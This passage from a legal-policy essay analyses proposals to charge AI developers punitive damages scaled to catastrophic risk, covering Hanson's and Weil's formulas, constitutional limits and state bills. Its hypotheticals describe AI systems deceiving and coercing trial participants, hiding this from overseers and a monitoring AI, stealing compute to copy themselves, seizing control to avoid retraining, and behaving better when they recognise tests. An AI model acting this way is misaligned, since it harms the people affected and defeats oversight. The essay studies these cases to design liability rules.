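If that developer is French, the court may find punitive damages of four times the compensation disproportionate. If it then refuses to enforce any of the judgment, as in *Fountaine Pajot*, the developer pays only the $50 million already collected. A German court would enforce the compensation, but it would have to decide whether that $50 million counts towards it. The developer would pay another $50 million if it does and another $100 million if it doesn't. Lutzi reports that Japan's Supreme Court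 faced this question in 2021 and counted the money towards the compensation, because in its view the punitive part did not exist.

The same American judgment would therefore cost the French developer $50 million, a German one $100 million or $150 million, and the American one $500 million. When European courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, they mainly protect European developers, such as Mistral in France, and weaken the incentive to take care that an American award would give those developers. American developers gain little, even if they own valuable subsidiaries in Europe, because a creditor can usually reach the parent's shares in those subsidiaries through an American court.

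An American developer's European assets would matter most after a disaster had used up everything it owned at home, when victims' losses would far exceed the money left. A European court that enforced only the compensatory part of a judgment would leave more for victims who had not yet recovered their losses. American bankruptcy law similarly puts punitive damages behind the claims of ordinary creditors when a company is liquidated.

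## Proposals to charge AI developers for catastrophes that did not happen

If a disaster bankrupts an AI developer, the victims can only share what is left of its assets. Two American proposals would charge the developer earlier, while it can still pay, by adding damages scaled to the risk of such a disaster to the compensation it owes for a smaller, related accident. In the AXRP interview, Weil describes this as pulling liability forward from cases where nobody could collect damages to ones where somebody can.

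Both proposals rely on ordinary lawsuits, so they need a claimant who has suffered some harm. If a hospital's staff stop an AI agent before it damages anything, nobody has a claim, so the developer owes nothing, however close the agent came to shutting down hundreds of hospitals. If the agent shuts down that one hospital, the hospital can sue and the court can add the charge for the wider risk.

The proposals differ in how a court would calculate that charge. Robin Hanson, an American economist, would have the court count warning signs, while Weil would have it estimate the expected harm of the catastrophe.

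### Hanson's formula

Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) addresses "foom", slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control. In Hanson's scenario, the system finds a huge and secret improvement, becomes an agent with wide ambitions, and changes its values as it grows. Its owners notice nothing alarming until it can resist them, and it then kills everyone.

Hanson is less worried about this than some people are, but he reasons that such a specific chain of events should have many near misses for every time it happens in full. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners without being capable enough to do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would work hard to avoid them, which would also make the worst case less likely.

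The formula is *D = (M + H) × F^N*. *D* is the total damages and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. Lawmakers would choose both. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
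- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property from someone other than its owner.

Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $1 million and *F* at 2, and an AI does $10 million of harm to which four of the eight conditions contributed. The damages are ($1 million + $10 million) × 2⁴, or $176 million, of which $10 million is compensation and $166 million is punitive. Each further condition doubles the total, which reaches about $2.8 billion if all eight contributed.

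The fixed sum *M* matters when an alarming incident does little harm. If an agent steals $10,000 of computing time while trying to copy itself out of its owner's reach, and six conditions contribute, the damages are about $65 million. Without *M*, they would be $640,000, which a large developer would hardly notice.

Hanson wanted a policy that would work reasonably well whoever is right about the danger. If foom is impossible, incidents that meet six or seven conditions should almost never happen, and developers will pay little extra. Courts also would not have to estimate the chance of extinction. But lawmakers would have to choose *M* and *F*, and raising *F* from 2 to 3 would increase the award in the four-condition case from $176 million to $891 million. Someone who thinks foom is likely will want a much higher *F* than someone who doesn't, so lawmakers would have to settle the disagreement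 about risk instead of courts. That may be an improvement, since developers would know *M* and *F* in advance.

The list of conditions is slightly out of date. Companies now routinely sell general-purpose models that work as agents, so many ordinary accidents would meet two conditions and cost the developer at least four times the harm. The list also fits cases where an AI escapes control much better than cases where a criminal misuses one. If a terrorist made a weapon using a chatbot that followed instructions, perhaps only the wide range of tasks and the negligent monitoring would count.

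Hanson would combine the formula with compulsory insurance and with strict liability, because courts cannot easily judge how much care an unfamiliar danger requires. In a note added in 2024, he said most of the money should go to a "much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the foom scenario, thought the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide.

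### Weil's formula

Weil's proposal covers any uninsurable catastrophe, whether from misuse or malfunction. It aims to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil 2024) gives the punitive damages for a single plaintiff as *S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*. *N* is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that no court could make anyone pay for, and is unrelated to Hanson's count of conditions.

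This sum is divided among the victims by the fraction *CP/CT*, where *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages and *CT* is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct. A plaintiff who suffered 1% of that harm starts with 1% of *N*.

The fraction *EP/EA* then adjusts the share according to how closely the injury relates to the catastrophe. *EP* is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when a developer prevents injuries like this one. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm.

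Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug then makes the participants seriously ill. In a way everyone was lucky, because the system was only running a drug trial when it revealed that it would deceive people. The company could not have counted on such luck when it released the system.

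Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, supposes that the trial does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, and that the court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Expected uncompensable harm | 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion |
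| *CP* | One plaintiff's compensation | $100,000 |
| *CT* | Total compensable harm | $10 million |
| *EP/EA* | Relative elasticity | 1 |
| *S* | One plaintiff's punitive damages | **$20 million** |

Each participant receives 200 times their compensation, and the developer pays $2.01 billion in total. Hanson's formula would give at most $176 million with the values above, because no more than four of the conditions seem to apply. The two formulas would agree on this case if *F* were about 3.7.

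A plaintiff whose relative elasticity is ½ receives $10 million instead of $20 million, but the developer's total bill stays the same because *EA* is an average. Suppose the system deceived 50 of the participants and injured the other 50 through an ordinary dosing mistake. If the elasticity is 0.6 for the deception and 0.2 for the mistake, the average is 0.4. Each deceived participant then receives $30 million and each of the others $10 million, and the developer still pays $2 billion in punitive damages. The elasticities affect only how the money is divided, so the awards would be the same if all the elasticities were ten times smaller, even though preventing such injuries would then do very little to prevent a catastrophe.

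The total therefore depends mainly on *N*. Weil suggests that specialist evaluators could estimate, for each route to disaster, the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that it would take it if capable. If a model has a 4% chance of being able to disable a national power grid, and a 5% chance of doing so if able, the risk from that route is 0.2%. Adding up the risks from all the identified routes gives a minimum, since the evaluators will have missed some routes.

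The risk of extinction can make up most of this sum even when extinction is very unlikely. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system with a 0.01% risk of killing a million people and a 0.0001% risk of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, the first risk adds $1 billion to *N*. The second adds $80 billion, even if the court counts only the about eight billion people now alive.

The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer would have known when it trained or released the model. The accident does not make the earlier risk greater, although Weil accepts that how a system failed can show what its developer should have known. In an American trial, each side would call experts and the jury would choose a figure. The judge would decide beforehand whether the law allowed punitive damages, and could overturn a figure that no reasonable jury could have reached.

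### Two meanings of *CT*

Weil defines *CT* as the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause, but suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. Weil reasons that the developer would withdraw a system once it proved dangerous. The clinical-trial figures are based on the harm actually done.

The choice makes a large difference. If the chance of the clinical-trial accident was 10% at the time of release, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million actually done.

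| How the court measures *CT* | *CT* | Punitive damages if the accident happens | What the developer expects to pay at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm actually done | $10 million | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Harm expected at release | $1 million | $20 billion | **$2 billion** |

Only expected harm achieves Weil's aim, because the developer then expects to pay the full $2 billion. It is also the only measure consistent with Weil's claim that a developer cannot reduce its expected punitive damages by making small accidents rarer while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. If the accident becomes half as likely, *CT* halves and the award doubles, so the expected payment stays the same. If a court uses the harm actually done, the award stays at $2 billion, so halving the chance of the accident also halves the expected payment.

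But the better measure leads to an award of $20 billion, which a developer with $5 billion cannot pay. The award has to be larger when a near miss is less likely, so the proposal can run into the judgment-proof problem it was meant to avoid.

### What Weil would change in American law

Weil set out the full proposal in January 2024. Ramakrishnan notes that the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Its main elements seem to have remained stable, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which introduces a talk Weil gave in February 2026, still lists strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

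American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil expects that most victims of AI could not prove either, and would let courts award punitive damages for ordinary negligence and even under strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer might well owe punitive damages under existing law if it released a model it knew was very likely to malfunction badly. Weil's change would therefore matter most for developers that did not know how dangerous their model was.

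Courts would also have to count harm that never happened. American punitive damages already account for harm that goes unpunished, as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula, but that harm did occur, and the wrongdoer tends to escape liability for it. Weil argues that punitive damages serve the same purpose in both situations, because compensation alone deters too little.

Weil would establish strict liability by having the law treat the training and release of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges would agree. They have generally refused to apply this rule to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law also excludes common activities, and developing powerful models becomes more common every year. A legislature could still declare the activity abnormally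 dangerous.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how strict liability would affect useful models. Weil says that if AI benefits outsiders, the government should subsidise it and still make developers pay for the risks. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help with particular uses. Suppose a user asks a model for code that is probably for an innocent purpose but could help an attacker. A developer that must pay for any attack has a reason to block the request, however large the general subsidy. Only a subsidy for providing that kind of code would change its decision, and no government is likely to design one for every use of a general-purpose model. This is a good answer, but it matters less for a catastrophic capability that few people need for innocent purposes.

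Some of the changes need legislation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, so that someone who lost $100,000 would receive a smaller windfall than $20 million. A statute could also announce the new rules before the first accident, which courts cannot do because they only decide the cases that reach them.

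Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or its investors to put up enough capital. Even a developer that dismisses the risk would then pay for it immediately through its premiums. However, California and New York do not let companies insure against punitive damages, and would have to change that rule before premiums could reflect the charge for uninsurable risk.

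### Constitutional limits on large awards

The US Constitution limits punitive damages, and no American legislature can remove those limits. The Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive award violates the right to due process, and it considers the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a man whose repainted car was worth $4,000 less than he had thought. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation and warned against ratios far above nine to one.

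If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensatory damages, each participant in the clinical trial could receive $900,000 in punitive damages instead of $20 million. The developer would pay $90 million, less than a twentieth of the risk it had created. Hanson's award of $166 million in punitive damages on top of $10 million in compensation would also exceed the limit. With three conditions instead of four, the punitive award would be $78 million and might be allowed.

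Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow high multiples, but points out that some precedents support them. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), a dispute over oil and gas rights in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation. The leading opinion took into account the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme would have done if it had succeeded, so American courts can already consider some harm that never happened.

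It is doubtful whether this reasoning extends to AI catastrophes. In *BMW v. Gore*, the Court referred to harm "likely to result" from the conduct, and a 0.2% risk hardly fits that description. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), brought by a smoker's widow, it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and almost all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would fall on other people.

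The Court did allow juries to consider the danger to others when judging how badly the defendant behaved. A jury could therefore hear about the risk of catastrophe and award more because of it, but it probably could not multiply that risk by $1 trillion and add the result to the damages. Weil could reply that the *Philip Morris* rule protects defendants from paying twice when other victims sue, and that nobody can sue over a catastrophe that did not happen. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that argument, and a developer facing a $2 billion award would certainly ask for a ruling.

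A legislature might avoid the limit on ratios by making the excess a civil penalty owed to the state. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines would then apply and require the penalty to be roughly proportionate to the gravity of the offence. A state might find a large penalty easier to defend than a 200-to-one award to a private person, but not if the developer's only wrong was releasing a model that turned out to be dangerous.

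### What legislators have proposed instead

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for US states in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, which would settle the question that Ramakrishnan thinks courts would decide the other way. Developers would be strictly liable, but only if a model caused one of the following:

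- the death of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill does not provide for punitive damages or a charge for harm that did not happen. The participants in Weil's clinical trial could not use it, because the system injured only 100 people and killed none. They would have to sue under existing law and, in a negligence claim, prove fault.

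Weil would charge developers while the harm is still small, whereas the model bill makes them strictly liable only once the harm is very large. If a court values each life at $10 million, 100 deaths would mean $1 billion in damages, and a developer with $5 billion could pay for at most 500 deaths. The bill would give that developer more incentive to prevent disasters that kill between 100 and 500 people, but would add little incentive to prevent anything worse. It also does not require developers to carry insurance.

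The bill mainly addresses a different problem, the difficulty of proving fault. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to shift liability to the businesses that use their models. Those businesses would be exempt from the new liability, while all the frontier developers that contributed to a model would share it. Under Weil's proposal, by contrast, a victim could potentially sue the developer, the company that adapted the model and the company that deployed it.

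The thresholds may be easier to reach than they look, because deaths and injuries over any twelve months count together. A popular model that gave fatal medical advice to 100 people in separate incidents would qualify. This makes the bill more useful to victims than its title suggests, but liability for the hundredth death could depend on 99 earlier, unrelated deaths.

The state attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no upper limit if the model had disrupted critical infrastructure. A court could in theory base that unlimited penalty on how much worse the disruption might have been, but the bill does not direct it to do so or provide a method.

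Another bill uses similar thresholds to protect developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or $1 billion of damage, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements would count as having met this condition, so following European rules could protect it from claims by American victims.

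A Michigan bill comes closer to penalising a near miss than Hanson's and Weil's proposals, which require a victim. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* says the bill would let children harmed by certain chatbots claim punitive damages, and let the attorney general impose a civil penalty even if no child had been harmed. But the bill is about chatbots that encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations with children, and it would not measure damages by the risk of a larger disaster.

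Neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the French civil sanction uses that measure either.

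## Whether such damages would make developers more careful

No court has yet ordered an AI developer to pay damages for a catastrophe that did not happen, so there are no data on how developers would respond. The argument that they would take more care relies on an economic model in which a developer compares the cost of safety with the damages it expects to pay. In that model, risk-scaled damages work only if the developer expects a near miss to lead to a judgment, can pay that judgment, and has no cheaper way to avoid it than making a catastrophe less likely.

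### How likely a near miss has to be

Let *N* be the expected harm that no court could make anyone pay for, as in Weil's formula, and let *q* be the chance that a near miss leads to a judgment against the developer before any catastrophe. If the award is *A*, the developer expects to pay *qA*, which equals *N* only when *A* = *N/q*.

In the clinical-trial case, *N* is $2 billion, so if *q* is 10%, the award must be $20 billion. Weil's formula gives the same award when the court uses the harm expected at release.

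A developer can pay no more than the sum of its assets and insurance, *W*. Risk-scaled damages therefore work fully only if *qW* is at least *N*. Weil's work does not include this condition or the calculations based on it. The table applies the condition to the clinical-trial case and a developer that can pay $5 billion, ignoring the much smaller compensatory damages.

| Chance of a judgment (*q*) | Award needed (*N/q*) | What the developer can pay of it | What it expects to pay at release |
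|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | **$2 billion** |
| 40% | $5 billion | $5 billion | **$2 billion** |
| 10% | $20 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $200 billion | $5 billion | $50 million |

When *q* is below 40%, the developer expects to pay for only part of the risk it creates and gains nothing from a modest reduction in that risk. If *q* is 10%, halving *N* cuts the award from $20 billion to $10 billion, but the developer loses its $5 billion either way.

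Even then, the developer has more at stake than under ordinary liability, where it loses the $5 billion only if the catastrophe happens. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.2%, its expected loss is $10 million under ordinary liability, compared with $500 million under the scheme if *q* is 10%. How much the scheme adds depends on the ratio of the probability of a near miss to that of a catastrophe. For the scheme to work fully, that ratio must be at least the ratio of the catastrophic harm to what the developer can pay, which here is $1 trillion to $5 billion, or 200 to one.

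The condition is harder to meet for extinction, because in Weil's example a one-in-a-million risk of it adds $80 billion to *N*. The developer with $5 billion could not pay that even if a near miss were certain. A developer that could pay $400 billion would need a *q* of at least 20%. Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each in 2025, so the richest developers might meet the condition if near misses are fairly common.

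Damages can also prevent a bad release even when they don't cover the whole risk. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a company whose model has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The company would expect to make $50 billion by releasing the model, even though the release would be bad for the world. If the company could pay $400 billion in damages, it would hold the model back once the chance of having to pay that amount exceeded 12.5%, because it would then expect to pay more than it gained.

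### Whether near misses would happen

Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that the mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, meaning smaller harms that reveal the danger. In the interview, Weil explains that the mechanism needs only a high probability that each dangerous system will produce a warning shot before it causes a catastrophe, not thousands of warning shots. If a statute sets out the rule in advance, developers may even be careful enough that no such case reaches court.

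Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worries more specifically that a very capable AI system might either behave well or do enormous harm without being caught, with little in between.

Weil replies that a dangerous system could still reveal itself. It might have a narrow goal, such as finishing the clinical trial, that getting caught afterwards wouldn't undermine. Or it might try to seize control before it is capable of succeeding, because retraining could otherwise change its goals first. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer that can't tell which one it has built would have to guard against both.

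This is a reasonable answer for systems with varied and unpredictable flaws. It is weaker for a system that can judge its own chances well, because such a system would wait until it was likely to succeed. The answer also fits some kinds of misuse better than others. Criminals would probably use a model for many small cyberattacks before anyone used it for a huge one, but a failed attempt to make a biological weapon might injure nobody, and then nobody could sue.

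A near miss must also lead to a judgment. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of causing a near miss, the victims have a 50% chance of tracing it to the developer, and they then have a 40% chance of winning. Then *q* is only 10%. Most claims settle before judgment, but this does little harm to deterrence if the settlement reflects what a court would probably have awarded.

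Nobody has measured *q*. Weil says in the interview that it is unclear how likely different kinds of harm are and whether some kinds of failure have no smaller version. Records of AI incidents could eventually show how often small accidents happen, but they cannot show how many precede a catastrophe until catastrophes have happened.

### Preventing the accident but not the disaster

A developer could also respond by suppressing near misses. Suppose the developer with $5 billion stops its system from recruiting trial participants but does nothing about the system's tendency to deceive people. If this cuts *q* from 40% to 10%, the developer's expected payment falls from $2 billion to $500 million, although the catastrophic risk is unchanged. The world may even be more dangerous, because people lose a warning that might have led them to withdraw the system.

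Weil worries about this too. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, such measures are unprofitable unless they eliminate compensable harm altogether. But suppression becomes profitable before that point, as soon as the required award exceeds what the developer can pay. For this developer, that happens when *q* falls below 40%.

The elasticity term in Weil's formula is meant to help by assigning more of the punitive damages to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If courts do not fully raise awards as accidents become rarer, a developer saves most by preventing the injuries most closely linked to catastrophe. But the formula gives each injury one elasticity, and the developer may have several ways to prevent it. Training the system to be honest and blocking it from recruiting would both protect the participants, but only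 the honesty training would make a catastrophe less likely. A court would have to determine which precaution the developer would have chosen, and the developer might well have chosen the cheaper one.

It is also unclear who could measure an elasticity. Evaluators could train a model not to deceive people in one setting and check whether it still deceives them in others. This would show whether the precaution generalises, but not how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. The developer is usually best placed to run the experiment, but it has a large financial interest in the result.

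The results of existing experiments can be hard to interpret. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI found that training models not to scheme reduced their covert behaviour in tests but also made them more aware of their situation. The models may therefore have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. A court that treated the whole improvement as a real reduction in covert behaviour would overestimate the elasticity.

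Weil sees no strong reason to think that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms would leave large risks untouched, but there is no strong evidence that they would reduce those risks either. The answer probably depends on the accident, since a fix for a dosing mistake might not affect a system's honesty.

### Estimating a risk that never materialised

Weil expects juries to make mistakes about *N* but thinks this matters little if they are as likely to set it too high as too low. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award, and errors in both directions leave the average unchanged.

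This holds only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $4 billion, and a jury is equally likely to choose $1 billion or $7 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $5 billion pays either $1 billion or $5 billion, an average of $3 billion. Uncertainty about *N* therefore weakens deterrence even if juries are unbiased. A constitutional limit on awards has the same effect, because it reduces only the high ones.

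Estimates of *N* could differ enormously. If the victims' expert puts the risk of extinction at one in 10,000 and the developer's expert puts it at one in a billion, *N* is $8 trillion by the first estimate and $80 million by the second. Trout objects that courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely and not use all the available information.

Weil would base the estimates on model evaluations. Evaluations in 2026 measure capabilities better than they predict behaviour in real use, partly because models often recognise when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) examined how well 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the four open-source models would rate the test as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On some benchmarks, three of the leading commercial models gave an average probability above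 83% that they were looking at a test.

Evaluators already take seriously the possibility that a model will behave differently when it recognises a test, although it will not necessarily do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

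The problem may be worst for the behaviour that matters most to *N*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model given such a task could therefore reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details. If models behave better when they suspect a test, evaluations will understate *N*, and juries that rely on them will be biased in the developer's favour.

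Testing also cannot establish very small probabilities directly. Suppose a model will carry out a million risky tasks and has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe in one of them. The risk per task is about two in a billion. Testers would need about 1.5 billion trials without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than that. Experts would instead have to infer the risk from the model's capabilities and its smaller failures, and other experts could reasonably disagree with each step.

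Victims may also have trouble finding those experts. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test frontier models. Many of these people may still own shares in their former employers, and the organisations need the developers' cooperation to access the models.

Weil's main reply is that any policy for reducing AI risk needs at least an implicit estimate of that risk. Regulators would have to make their estimate earlier and with less evidence, whereas a jury would know that the system had failed and how. Regulators would also have to know which precautions work, and Weil would rather leave that judgment to the companies, which have most of the expertise.

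The point about precautions is strong, but the comparison of estimates is weaker, because a regulator may not need a precise estimate of the harm. In Ramakrishnan's example of the developer with $5 billion, moving from the advanced safety regime to the comprehensive one costs another $150 million and cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. The move is worth making if the catastrophe would cost more than $37.5 billion. A regulator confident of that can require the comprehensive regime without deciding whether the harm would be $100 billion or $1 trillion, while a jury setting damages would have to choose a figure.

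The jury's extra evidence from the accident is also less useful than it seems. *N* is the risk as it appeared at release, so the accident helps the jury only where it reveals something the developer should already have known by then. Evaluators can use the accident more broadly, to choose which routes to catastrophe to study.

Legislators could avoid case-by-case estimates with a fixed formula like Hanson's. Weil considers that formula arbitrary because it gives every condition equal weight and treats matters of degree, such as how much an AI is improving itself, as yes-or-no questions. But Weil would welcome a better formula whose inputs juries could estimate easily. Hanson's formula also ignores *q*, so developers would pay too little if near misses were rarer than lawmakers had assumed.

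### Cheaper responses than safety

Trout's remaining objections concern how developers would interpret the threat of damages. Punitive damages for this purpose would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional, so developers would discount the threat before any court ruled on it. If the developer in the clinical-trial case expects to pay only the $90 million that a nine-to-one limit would allow, a *q* of 10% reduces its expected cost to $9 million.

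Trout also calls the signal to developers "very oblique and noisy", and thinks developers might consider powerful legal teams a less risky investment than safety. The arithmetic supports this concern, because under a $2 billion award, persuading the jury that the risk was 0.1% instead of 0.2% saves the developer $1 billion, as much as actually halving the risk before release. Strict liability does not solve the problem, because the parties would still argue about *N*. Trout instead proposes that developers pay a fee before training a model, so that they know in advance which risks to reduce.

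Lawsuits may still deter developers by damaging their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies in which such damage deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. These studies are not about AI, but they suggest that a near-miss trial could make developers more careful even if the award were far below *N*. The effect might be weaker under strict liability, because victims who don't have to prove fault have less reason to investigate and publicise what the company did wrong.

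Companies also care about more than their current assets. In the later article on insurance, Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. This is an intuition, not evidence, but the reasons behind it are plausible. These companies are racing for a market that their investors expect to be huge, so delay may seem more dangerous to them than a lawsuit. But the prospect of future profits could also make them more careful, because they would lose those profits if they went bankrupt.

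Another problem is that developers may be too optimistic. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that most underestimate the danger. If five developers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release its model. This is one reason Weil wants insurance to be compulsory.

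A very large award could even make a developer more reckless while the case was pending. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has caused more harm than it can pay for and "gambles for resurrection" by taking further risks. Risk-scaled damages could put a developer in this position after a small accident. Suppose a developer with $5 billion expects to lose a $20 billion case. Its owners will end up with nothing if it plays safe. But if it rushes out a dangerous model that has a 10% chance of earning $25 billion, they have a 10% chance of keeping $10 billion. A fault rule might restrain the company somewhat, since it could still hope to win and would not want the jury to see it behaving recklessly.

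### A reason not to look for risks

Liability can also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that tests its product creates evidence that victims can use against it. The tests may help prove that the product caused the harm, and may show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Lawyers know this pattern from toxic substance cases, but nobody has measured the effect on AI developers.

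Whether developers investigate new dangers matters more for AI because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them. If they do not investigate a new danger, regulators and independent researchers may not find it in time.

Testing can help a defendant too. When the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over its chatbot's role in the death, the company relied partly on the safety tests it had run before release. That defence works only if liability depends on fault. Under strict liability, the company would owe compensation however well it had tested, and victims could still use the results to help prove causation or seek larger damages.

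Liability also gives developers a reason to make their models harder to trace. A company that gives customers access over the internet can keep records of what they do, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove that the attacker used it. Ramakrishnan points out that liability therefore favours publishing the model, which is the riskier kind of release. Unlike strict liability, a fault rule partly offsets this, because a jury might find the riskier release negligent.

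Weil's proposal could strengthen the incentive not to test for risks, because *N* depends on what the developer knew or should have known. Suppose a developer assumes that its model carries a 0.02% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe but suspects that a thorough test would reveal a risk of 0.2%. Fixing the model would cost $500 million and bring the risk down to 0.02%. If the developer tests and fixes the model, it expects to pay $700 million, which is $500 million for the repair plus $200 million in damages. If it does not test, it expects to pay $200 million if the court accepts its ignorance and $2 billion if the court decides that it should have known about the higher risk.

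Assuming the developer can pay and awards fully reflect *q*, it will test only if it thinks there is more than about a 28% chance that it will have to pay for what it should have known. Victims could find this difficult to prove, because they would have to show what the test would have found if someone had run it.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate harms, disclose them or hire independent evaluators. If such a rule doubled the charge to $4 billion for the developer that should have tested, the threshold would fall from 28% to about 13%. Directors and officers could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not used independent evaluators, which would give them a reason to investigate even when the company could not pay.

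Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document their risks, and treat doing so as evidence of reasonable care. They also suggest strict liability for some risks, so that a developer could not escape liability by avoiding evidence of its own negligence. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, has since argued that strict liability could make matters worse by giving developers more reason to avoid evidence that their models cause harm. A duty to test before release avoids that dispute because it applies whether or not anyone is later injured, but someone must have the authority to check the tests.

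## Whether damages for near misses could fit into civil-law systems

Risk-scaled damages would be new even in the United States. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, by Weil, calls the changes they require "big asks to make of common law courts". Judges in civil-law countries have even less room to make such changes, because they work under the compensation principle, so a European version would almost certainly need a statute. Some obstacles to such a statute are principles that shape the whole law of damages or have constitutional force. Others are ordinary legislation that a parliament can amend, or problems that careful drafting can avoid.

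Weil's clinical trial example is a good test case. It includes $10 million in compensation for the 100 participants and another $2 billion in damages for the 0.2% risk of a catastrophe.

### Whether a risk can count as damage

A civil-law claimant has to show damage, a ground of liability such as fault, and a causal link between them. The participants can show all three for their own injuries and recover $10 million. If someone had stopped the system before it recruited anyone, nobody would have a claim.

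Money spent to prevent a threatened harm is a partial exception. One of the two model codes, the Principles of European Tort Law, treats reasonable spending of this kind as damage. Suppose a flaw in an AI agent shuts down one hospital, and 300 others each pay engineers €20,000 to disconnect the same agent. Under that code, those 300 hospitals could claim €6 million in total, even though the agent never harmed them. But the sum depends on what the engineers charged, not on how many patients the flaw threatened.

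EU law came closer to treating risk itself as damage in a dispute over heart devices. In 2005 a company that sold pacemakers in Germany found that a component sealing some of them might decay and cause the battery to run out early and without warning. It advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers and supplied new ones free. Two patients had theirs replaced, and nobody tested the old ones before destroying them. The patients' health insurer claimed €2,655 for one patient and €5,914 for the other.

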